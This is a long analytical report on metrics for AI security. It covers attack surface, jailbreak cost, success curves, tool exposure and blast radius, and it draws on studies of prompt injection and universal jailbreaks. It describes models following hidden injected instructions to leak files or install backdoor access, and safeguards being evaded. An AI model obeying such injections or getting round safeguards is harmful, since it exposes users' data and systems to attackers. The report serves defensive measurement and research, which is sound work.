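The 2007 study tested the metric's assumptions. In a survey of 20 experienced system administrators, 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, 85% agreed about data, and 70% agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. They did not clearly agree about channel protocols or data types. The researchers also extracted 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins. Flaws in methods with higher privileges tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access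 rights tended to have lower ones.

Those ratings were Microsoft's own judgement of how harmful each flaw was and how hard it was to exploit. The study therefore shows that the metric matches how experts think about security, not that it predicts attacks. Manadhata and colleagues say they did not validate specific results such as the FTP comparison, and that they planned to compare scores with real attacks in future.

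Their most persuasive evidence is a case in which a smaller attack surface stopped a real attack. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted this interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, so the worm did not affect that version.

The metric counts opportunities for attack, not flaws, so a program with a larger attack surface may have fewer flaws than one with a smaller attack surface. It doesn't estimate the probability of an attack or account for the attacker's skill and resources. Manadhata and Wing intend it only for comparing similar systems. In their example, a system with 1,000 entry points that each have a ratio of 1 scores higher than a system with one entry point that has a ratio of 999, although the first seems safer.

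### CVSS, a score for flaws already found

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of one known flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, which privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. The analyst also rates the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. If the attack is easy in every respect and the harm to all three is high, the flaw usually scores 9.8. If only the complexity changes from low to high, the score falls to 8.1.

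CVSS scores known flaws, so a program without any has no score, but it still has an attack surface. CVSS also measures severity rather than the probability of an attack, though companies often use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

An analyst could use CVSS to rate a finished prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak files. But CVSS rates attack complexity only as low or high, so the score doesn't show whether the injection took 50 queries to find or 500,000. Each score also covers only one flaw, so the entry is closed once the company has blocked that injection, even though an iterative attacker can search for another wording.

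### Entry points when everything is text

A chat service accepts every request through the same text channel, so counting entry points hardly distinguishes one service from another. In Cisco's tests, single messages succeeded far more often against Amazon's Nova Micro than against Claude Opus 4.5, though both models receive text in much the same way. The difference is in how the models respond, which the metric leaves out by setting every p to 1.

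Putting p back into the formula is also difficult. A language model's text channel has no single value of p, since the chance of a successful attack grows with the attack budget. In ordinary software, a method either has an exploitable flaw or it doesn't, and p expresses the analyst's uncertainty about which.

In *Beyond the Attack Surface*, Munaiah and Meneely object to counting entry points even in ordinary software, because software is much more complicated than its surface. They propose measures based on random walks through a program's call graph, which shows which functions call which others. Developers have no such map of the inside of a language model, where harmless and harmful requests go through largely the same calculations.

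The idea of an untrusted data item carries over better, because a web page that contains a prompt injection is one. Access rights also matter, since anyone can email a company but perhaps only employees can edit its internal documents. Counting individual items makes little sense, however, because one more page makes no difference to an agent that can already browse billions. It is more useful to count the kinds of source an agent reads and record who can write to each.

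Indirect entry points are harder to account for. The comparison of FTP servers left them out because the researchers had no tool that could trace data from one method to the next. In an agent, anything the model reads may influence anything it writes afterwards, including its instructions to tools and other agents. Unless separate software tracks the source of each piece of text, as CaMeL does, an analyst has to assume that untrusted text can reach every tool the model controls.

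### Effort is mostly search

The metric estimates effort from access rights because in ordinary software these often determine who can use a method. For a chat service, nearly every attacker has the access rights of an ordinary customer. A jailbreak copied from a forum and one that takes 660,000 queries to find would therefore get the same effort score.

Access rights still matter in some cases. An attacker whose account is exempt from bans can search for much longer than one whose account the company closes after three suspicious messages, and an attacker with the model's weights can use gradient attacks. But these rights determine only what kind of search is possible, not how long it will take.

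The ratio becomes unstable if an analyst replaces the effort score with a number of queries. For example, an agent might have a damage potential of 5 and safeguards that hold until an attacker has sent 660,000 queries. Its ratio is then 5/660,000, or about 0.000008. If the attacker publishes a reusable jailbreak, the next person needs only one query and the ratio jumps to 5, although nobody has changed the agent. The original metric avoids such jumps because it depends only on the system's design. Search effort also depends on the attacker's method and on what other people have already found, so it needs to be measured separately, and each measurement needs a date.

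### Damage depends on privileges

Damage potential carries over best, at least for agents. An attacker who takes over a method in an FTP server gains the method's privileges. Similarly, an attacker who deceives an agent can use its tools with the agent's permissions. A developer can list these permissions without knowing how often the model will be deceived. The list stays accurate when someone discovers a new jailbreak, and it needs updating only when the agent's tools or permissions change.

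Privilege is a less useful measure of potential damage for jailbreaks of a chat service. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the damage comes from the content of the answer, and the model needs no special privilege to give it. Manadhata and Wing's estimates cover only technical damage, such as gaining control of a machine, though they say their framework could include other kinds.

Adding up the damage that each tool could do separately can also mislead. An agent poses little risk of leaks if it can read private files but can't send anything out, or if it can send messages but has nothing private to read. An agent that can do both can leak the files. Howard and colleagues accepted a similar weakness in the Windows score, which treated a socket opened by an administrator's service the same as any other socket. Measures for agents with tools have to account for such combinations.

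### Ranking two deployments of the same model

One could reply in the metric's defense that its inventors meant it only as a relative measure. Two deployments of the same model share its weaknesses, so an analyst may be able to rank them without knowing how hard the model is to deceive.

This works when one deployment can do everything the other can and more. Suppose an assistant reads incoming email and internal documents and can send email to anyone. A restricted version, using the same model, reads only the documents and can send email only to colleagues. Any attack that could work on the restricted version could also work on the full one, so the restricted version has the smaller attack surface whatever weights the analyst chooses. The argument assumes that the model behaves the same way in both versions, which may not be true if their reasoning settings differ, as Cisco's results for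 Grok 4.1 Fast suggest.

When neither deployment contains the other, the ranking depends on the weights, as it did for the FTP servers. Suppose one assistant reads email from strangers but can only change the user's calendar, while a second reads only internal documents but can send email to anyone. Suppose also that changing the calendar has a damage potential of 3 and sending email has 5, and that effort is 1 for strangers and 3 for employees. The first assistant then scores 3/1, or 3.0, and the second scores 5/3, or about 1.7. If sending email has a damage potential of 12 instead, the second assistant scores 4.0 and the order reverses.

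A ranking can also become outdated when users change the settings. Howard and colleagues point out that a system with most features turned off loses its advantage as the owner turns them on. A restricted assistant would lose its advantage in the same way as users connected it to their calendars, files and bank accounts.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much safer the better deployment is. Suppose an attacker can reach an agent through two sources of text and has a 99% chance of eventually succeeding through each. If the sources are independent and equally easy to use, removing one halves the score for data items, but the attacker's chance of success only falls from 99.99% to 99%, because a persistent attacker can use the other source. Reducing the attack surface helps far more when it blocks a whole group of attackers, as it did with the Sasser worm, or removes the agent's ability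 to take the action they want.

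## Measuring how much effort an attack takes

An attack surface score leaves out how long an attacker must search, so testers measure that separately. They may record the share of goals an attacker reaches within a given number of attempts, the time to the first success, or the expert hours or money spent. All of these measures depend on the attacker's method as well as the model, and one model can look safer than another on one measure and less safe on a different one.

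### Success curves

A success curve gives ASR@N at several values of N. Anthropic publishes points on such curves for prompt injection in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the attacker's chance of success was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance, the second figure would be

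1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 = 2.96%,

or about 3%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The attempts must therefore have been unequal or related to each other. The same is true of two other models in the card.

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15, with equal and independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
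| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, Opus 5's two figures would fit if it had a 6% chance of failing on each attempt in 3.3% of scenarios and never failed in the rest. The curve would then level off at 3.3%. A Beta distribution fits the same two figures but predicts about 7% after 200 attempts, while assuming the same chance in every scenario would give 33%. Two points on a curve are therefore little help in predicting how often a more patient attacker would succeed, and a forecasting method such as SABER needs the number of successes for each goal.

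Most of these attempts were probably not iterative, because Anthropic took the attacks from a red-teaming competition. The curve therefore describes an attacker who works through a set of prewritten attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the set contains 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, and Anthropic built the test with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable with the others because competitors had attacked that model directly, and an attack usually works best on the model its author practised on.

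Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers that refine their attacks. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice, attacked the model. In the browser test, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. These are the results with the model's reasoning switched on.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with extra safeguards |
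|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Shade's attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but it broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. Its roughly 15 computer-use successes all came from that one scenario. A developer could remove every known computer-use failure by fixing that scenario, but would have to fix 13 scenarios to do the same for coding.

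Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. However, the coding test was lenient towards the model in one respect, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios with earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to the new ones. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

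The results also depend on what the agent is doing. In coding, 0.45% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, a slightly lower rate than for Opus 5. In the browser without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded, eight times the rate for Opus 5. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 separated its results in this way and that other developers' cards did not. Comparing companies therefore requires running the same test on all their models. Anthropic did this with its 15-attempt test, in which the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5%.

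Comparisons over time are difficult for a similar reason. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark, on which TechFeed says Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The difference between 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5 therefore doesn't measure the improvement between the two models.

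Small tests add to the uncertainty. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reported attack success rates of 78.6% within 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If Anthropic also used 14 scenarios in the earlier test, a different result in just one would have changed the success rate by about seven percentage points.

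Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions.

### Time to the first success

A tester can record when an attack first achieves each goal, instead of choosing a few values of N. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Helpful to a Fault* for agents that a user tries to involve in an illegal task. Their attacking program invents a harmless-looking persona and a plan with several phases, which they call a strategy. It works through the plan in a conversation of up to ten turns, adapting whenever the agent refuses or falls short. A jailbreak succeeds when the agent has completed every phase. The program tries up to ten strategies for each task.

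Let S be the number of the first strategy that works. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, supplies two functions:

Sur(s) = Pr(S > s) and Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s) = 1 − Sur(s).

Sur(s) is the chance that the agent has withstood s strategies, and Dis(s) is the chance that one of them has worked. If one strategy counts as one attempt, Dis(s) is the same as ASR@s. Talokar and colleagues add up its values to get a single score, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

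RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10).

An agent that always gives in to the first strategy scores 10, and one that always gives in to the tenth scores 1, although ASR@10 is 100% for both.

Survival analysis also handles unfinished tests. Suppose a tester tries one strategy on each of ten tasks and succeeds on two. The tester has only enough money to try a second strategy on four of the other eight, and succeeds on one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the share of tasks that survived each strategy, counting only the tasks it was tried on. This gives 8/10 × 3/4 = 60%, so the estimated chance of a success within two strategies is 40%. Dividing three successes by ten tasks gives only 30%, because it treats the four abandoned tasks as if they had survived the second strategy. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if the tester didn't abandon those tasks because they looked especially hard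 or easy.

Talokar and colleagues tested five models on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest RMJD, followed by GPT-5.1, and Qwen3-Next had the highest. The order was the same however many strategies they allowed, so a single well-chosen point on the curve would have ranked the models just as well, but RMJD is more useful when the curves cross.

Talokar and colleagues also compared languages by their hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works if all earlier ones have failed. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% confidence interval). They read the conversations and found that the main reason seemed to be clumsy tool use, which left the harmful task unfinished, so the lower hazard doesn't show that the model's safeguards work better in Telugu. A long time to the first successful attack can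 therefore reflect the agent's incompetence, and a more capable version might complete the harmful task sooner.

RMJD also depends on where the test ends. If it ends after ten strategies, an agent that resists all ten but would fail against an eleventh gets a perfect score of zero. Strategies also take different amounts of effort, because one may succeed after a few turns while another uses all ten turns.

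### Expert hours

Counting attempts is a poor measure of effort for skilled attackers, who may think for an hour before sending one message, so some developers report working time instead. The best-known example is the January 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues that introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks. Its title mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming".

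The simplest model of such a test assumes that experts find working attacks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of at least one discovery in t hours is then

1 − e^(−λt).

If testers find nothing in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate λ is about 3/T, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For example, if they spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the limit is one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in another 1,000 hours.

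A constant rate is a poor assumption for iterative attackers because they learn. If 150 people each worked for 20 hours, the total is 3,000 hours, but nobody has tested what one person could do with more than 20. A team that worked full-time for two months and shared its notes might find a jailbreak in fewer than 3,000 hours. Adding up hours also gives a beginner's hour the same weight as a specialist's. A useful report would give the total, the longest time any one person spent, and the participants' experience.

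An attacker's experience can matter a great deal. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues found that 6.3% of random combinations of known jailbreak techniques were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, the shares rose to 77% and 46%. Counting only the hours spent on the test would leave out the time it took to gain that experience.

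### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues express effort in dollars. They tested 1,000 random combinations of techniques, or variants, and the 500 that the red-teamer had chosen. Their requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested in stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain, and they counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

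| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It implies a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert paid $100 an hour would have to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in under 35 minutes to be cheaper than random search.

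The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated judges missed many successes. Timm and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 600 replies and found that the judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If these rates applied to every variant, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology the judges missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average. These misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't be the whole reason, because ten expert variants passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

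An average also answers a slightly different question from the one an attacker would ask. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten variants of the same trick are not ten separate chances of finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of finding the first one. In simplified notation, their formula is

cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K − K₁)] × (V/W) × R.

Here c is the average price of a query. The attacker tries each variant on K₁ = 8 requests, and a share s of the variants pass this quick screen. Those that pass face the full test, which brings their total to K = 103 requests. The square brackets therefore contain the average number of queries per variant. V is the number of variants, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker tries V/W variants for each success.

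R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful variants have no techniques in common, and rises the more they overlap. For two equally successful variants that share half of their combined techniques, R is 1.5.

Suppose a query costs 10 cents, 10% of 1,000 variants pass the screen, 50 should pass both tests, and R is 2. Each variant takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average. The attacker needs 20 variants per success, doubled to 40 for the overlap, so a success takes 700 queries and costs $70.

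With the real data, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Much of this cost comes from confirming that a variant is "universal". The full test uses 103 requests so that a variant with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 85% has an 80% chance. A stricter definition of "universal" takes fewer requests to check, so the estimated cost counterintuitively falls as the threshold rises. An attacker who wants only one answer and can recognise it does not need this test.

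When the researchers found nothing, W would be zero and the cost infinite, so they follow the rule of three and replace W with 3, which gives a lower limit of $14,200. They say with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong even for random search, because the formula gives an expected cost and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first variant. The limit is also the same whether or not the attacker screens variants first. If almost no variants pass the screen, screening should reduce the queries per variant from 103 to about eight, which would lower the expected cost.

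### Why the $14,200 limit does not bind an iterative attacker

The limit applies to an attacker who draws variants at random from FAR.AI's collection. After 1,000 failures, at most about 0.3% of such variants are likely to be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An iterative attacker can write messages that no combination of the 67 techniques would produce, so the share of random variants that work is very little help in estimating how long an iterative search would take.

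Timm and colleagues left iterative attacks out of their test, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The one-bit attacks by Davies and colleagues on classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI cost a few hundred dollars each, which shows that a search of several hundred thousand queries can cost far less than $14,200. Those attacks had different targets and used accounts exempt from bans, so their cost isn't the price of a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

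The limit could also be too low for many real attackers, because Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their software, and their formula leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. They say the dollar figures are better for comparing models than as absolute prices. The comparison between models is the most reliable part of the result. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 variants, hundreds of which worked on the other two models, and the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the formula's settings.

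### Cost relative to an undefended model

A developer who adds a safeguard may want to know how much harder it makes an attack. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before each reply. They measured the cost of a successful jailbreak as

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR,

and divided the result for the defended model by the result for the original one. They call this ratio the Defense Robustness Index. A value of 5 means that each success costs the attacker five times as much effort. The index is the product of two ratios, one for success rates and one for effort, which the table separates for four of their seven attacks.

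| Attack | ASR, original model | ASR with TRACE | Success rate divided by | Effort per request multiplied by | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 1.7% | 51 | 2.4 | 121.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 21.7% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| AMA | 48.3% | 19.2% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

For Crescendo, the index adds no information to the two success rates, because the attacker used about as many turns per request as before. For ICON, the index depends on very few events, because the 1.7% success rate is only two successes in 120 requests. One more success would lower the index to about 81, one fewer would double it to about 244, and none would make it infinite.

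The unit of effort also changes from attack to attack. Miah and colleagues count turns for Crescendo, search steps for Chain of Attack and AMA, and reformulated prompts for ICON. Dividing by the effort needed against the original model cancels the unit, so each index makes sense on its own, but an attack with an index of 11.5 doesn't necessarily take more effort than one with an index of 5.2. The index also depends on the original model. A safeguard added to a model that already resists most attacks may get a low index even if it makes attackers spend much more effort.

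A test's limit on attempts can also hide how much effort an attack takes. With TRACE, the average number of attempts for a separate, single-message attack rose from 3.5 to 8.0. But the test stopped at ten attempts, and the attacker had still not succeeded on 62% of the requests. The average of 8.0 is consistent with counting each of those requests as ten attempts, although the true number could be anywhere from 11 to many thousands.

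### The measures compared on one set of results

Suppose testers attack two models, A and B, with the same ten goals. They make up to ten attempts at each goal and stop when one succeeds. On model A, they achieve five goals, at attempts 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. On model B, they achieve eight, at attempts 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Including the goals they never achieve, the testers make 57 attempts on A and 75 on B. Each attempt costs $1 and takes an expert six minutes. Before the developers added safeguards, a success took an average of three attempts on A and one on B.

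| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 30% | 0% | B |
| ASR@10 | 50% | 80% | A |
| RMJD, up to ten attempts | 4.8 | 3.3 | B |
| Expert hours per success | 1.1 | 0.9 | A |
| Money per success | $11.40 | $9.38 | A |
| Cost relative to the undefended model | 3.8 | 9.4 | B |

All of these scores are correct. Model A fails quickly on some goals and withstands attacks on the others, while model B withstands every early attempt but eventually fails on most goals. An attacker who can hide only one injection in a web page therefore has a better chance against A, though a patient attacker with a particular goal would probably prefer to face B. Scores also disagree in real tests. *SoK* benchmarked attacks on seven metrics, and the results often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

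The cost per success is especially sensitive to the testers' stopping rule. Model A looks expensive mainly because the testers spent 50 attempts on five goals they never achieved. If they had given up on each goal after two attempts, a success on A would have cost $3.40, and they would have had no successes on B. An attacker who doesn't mind which goal they achieve would also give up early and try another.

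A score measured in dollars can change even if the model doesn't. If the price of an attempt falls from $1 to 10 cents, the cost of a success on B drops from $9.38 to 94 cents, while B's success curve and RMJD stay the same. FAR.AI's formula uses the provider's own price per query, so a company that doubled its prices would double its model's score and make the model look safer without improving any safeguard.

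A better attack method changes every measure. Suppose someone finds a technique that halves the attempts needed, rounding up, for each of the eight goals achieved against B. ASR@5 then rises from 20% to 80%, RMJD rises from 3.3 to 5.9, and the cost per success falls to $6.13. FAR.AI's results include a real example for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain, where the estimated cost is about $6,200 for an attacker who tests every variant in full and $581 for one who screens them first. Both calculations use the same model and variants, and differ only in the order of the attacker's work.

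Testers can keep their results useful for longer by publishing the number of queries and tokens as well as the dollar cost, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change. They can't correct in advance for better attack methods, so when one appears, they have to use it to attack the old model again, which is possible only while the developer still offers that model. Even an up-to-date cost measures only what the attacker spends, and a $58 jailbreak matters far more if it enables serious harm.

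## Measuring what a successful attack can reach

An office assistant built on a language model might read its user's email, search company files and send messages. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction to find confidential documents and send them to an outside address. One company lets the assistant search all its files, while another uses the same model but limits the search to one project folder. If the model behaves the same way in both, their success curves, which show how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts, will be identical. But a successful attack may expose salaries, contracts and passwords at the first company, and only one project's files at the second.

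The software around the model also affects what an attack can reach. If a third company blocks messages to outside addresses, its model may try to send the documents just as often, but they stay inside the company. A tester who counts leaks would then draw a much lower curve than before, while the curve for attempts would stay the same.

### Counting the risky tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the tools an agent could use at each step. They rate a tool as low-risk if it only reads or summarises, medium-risk if its effects are limited or reversible, and high-risk if it does something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving money. They define the attack surface as the number of medium- and high-risk tools available. A weighted version counts each medium-risk tool as 1 and each high-risk tool as 4.

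| Tool | Risk | Count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Search files | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Save a draft | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Send a message | High | 1 | 4 |
| Office assistant in total | | 2 | 5 |

A further measure, unauthorised exposure, counts only the risky tools that lack a required permission at that moment, such as a confirmed recipient. While the assistant is summarising an email, this count is also 2, because nobody has asked for a draft or a message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes having a valid credential from being authorised to take a particular action. The assistant's login may let it send any file to anyone, but a user who asks for a summary hasn't authorised it to send anything.

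Iyer and Babu propose hiding each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has established permission. They tested this in a simulated office with 100 tools, 26 of them risky. Their main tests used a scripted agent that follows an injected instruction whenever the required tool is available.

| Tools available to the agent | Average count | Average weighted count | Unauthorised exposures per task | Injections that succeeded |
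|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Those needed for the next step, with permission | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

Keyword matching removed 90% of the risky tools but stopped no injections. The permission check reduced successful injections from 25% to zero but hardly changed the number of risky tools. Even in this simulation, the number of tools therefore predicts attack success poorly, because an attacker needs only one particular tool to be available during the attack. Unauthorised exposure follows the success rate more closely, partly because the injections were written to request unauthorised tools and the agent always obeyed.

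Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, had exactly the same success rates as the scripted agent, 25% without the permission check and 0% with it. Seven models are unlikely to be equally easy to deceive, so the 25% may mostly reflect which tools were on offer. The models had few tools to choose from and, where the service allowed it, Iyer and Babu forced them to choose one at each step. The 0% is more informative because, as with CaMeL, it follows from the software's design rather than the model's judgement. Neither result shows that the counts predict attacks on real companies.

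The counts also don't distinguish between the first two companies in the example, because reading tools add nothing to the score. An assistant that can search every file scores the same as one limited to a single folder. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that individually harmless tools can be dangerous together, which their ratings don't capture. Their permission check also can't prevent misuse of a tool that has been permitted. If the user asks for a reply to a colleague, an injection could still change the reply's contents.

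The weights are a matter of judgement and can change a ranking, as with the damage potential-effort ratio for ordinary software. Iyer and Babu say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do this.

### The distance from an email to a harmful action

Another measure counts the steps between an attacker's text and an action that could cause harm. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, calls this the privilege-escalation distance. An analyst draws a map of the system with an arrow wherever one part can influence another. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, the distance is

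PED = min dist(u, π), for u in U and π in Π,

where dist(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from u to π. For the office assistant, one arrow leads from the email to the model and another from the model to the tool that sends messages, so the distance is 2. If the assistant has to save a draft and wait for the user's approval, the path becomes email, model, draft, approval, message, and the distance rises to 4.

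The measure uses the shortest path, so it can reveal a way around a safeguard. If the same assistant can also share files through a public link without approval, the distance is still 2. An analyst who looked only at the messages would miss this route.

However, every arrow normally counts as one step, however hard it is to get past. An approval that the user gives without reading the draft adds as much distance as one that stops nearly every attack. Passing a request through another agent also adds distance but may not add protection, as the attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues showed. *SoK* proposes the distance as a metric for testers, with a conceptual design for the tests. Whether systems with longer distances suffer fewer real attacks is an open question.

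### How far the damage spreads

Blast radius measures the consequences of an attack. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the highest of five levels that any unauthorised effect reaches. The examples in the table apply these levels to the office assistant.

| Level | Furthest effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assistant ignores the hidden instruction |
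| 1 | The current reply | It leaves a warning out of one summary |
| 2 | The rest of the session | It keeps following the attacker's instruction in later replies |
| 3 | The environment the agent runs in | It alters files inside its own isolated environment |
| 4 | The host machine, the network or files outside its workspace | It changes files on the company's server |

Wang and colleagues tested four open-source agents that analyse databases, with 150 attempts to make each one take an unauthorised action or reveal protected data. Two of the agents, DataInterpreter and DB-GPT, ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

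| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 76.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| DB-GPT | 59.3% | 10.7% | 18.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

Attacks had some effect on DB-GPT in 40.7% of cases and on DataInterpreter in only 24.0%. But 14 of the 36 successful attacks on DataInterpreter reached level 4, and none of those on DB-GPT did. DB-GPT runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept the attacks away from the host machine. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so many attacks never had a chance to work, and its lower rate of successful attacks doesn't mean it had better safeguards.

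When Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash instead, the success rate of the same kinds of attack fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 23%. A developer could therefore change the model to make attacks succeed less often and add a sandbox to limit the consequences of those that do.

The levels describe where an effect spreads, not how much harm it does. Suppose the office assistant sends the salary file to an attacker in a single message. An analyst might choose level 1, because the attack affects one request and changes nothing in the session, or level 4, because the file leaves through the network. In either case, sending a harmless file, such as the lunch menu, would get the same level.

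Blast radius also leaves out attacks that only make an agent give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues measured these separately. Databricks, a commercial service, blocked almost every attempt to make it do something unauthorised, but two kinds of attack that planted misleading documents made it give the attacker's figure, or one close to it, 80% of the time. An office assistant that reported a false sales figure might cause a costly decision without taking any unauthorised action.

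All of these were test attacks, so they don't show whether blast radius predicts the damage from real ones. Buyers may also be unable to measure blast radius themselves. Wang and colleagues needed detailed records of what each agent did, which the two commercial services in their study didn't provide.

### Which layer stopped the attack

An attack can fail because the model refused or because other software stopped it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates these cases by recording the traffic between the agent's software and its model, and sorts 900 attacks into four outcomes.

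| Outcome | What happened | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.11% |
| B | The model began the harmful part but stopped by itself | 13.78% |
| C | The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 9.11% |
| D | The attack succeeded | 27.00% |

The usual attack success rate would be 27%. The other rows show that the model complied fully in 325 cases (C and D together) and that the software stopped 82 of them, or 25%. Han's "interception rate" of 9.11% makes the software look weaker than it was, because most of the attacks it counts never reached the software.

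Han tested three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with five models from Chinese companies. The attacks tried to make an agent install a program that would give the attacker lasting access. Han ran one attack 20 times on each program, using the model Kimi K2.7 Code. It succeeded every time with Claude Code, 35% of the time with Hermes and never with OpenClaw. The model complied at least partly in every OpenClaw run, but OpenClaw prevented the harm, so using the same model in a different program could raise the success rate from zero to a very high one.

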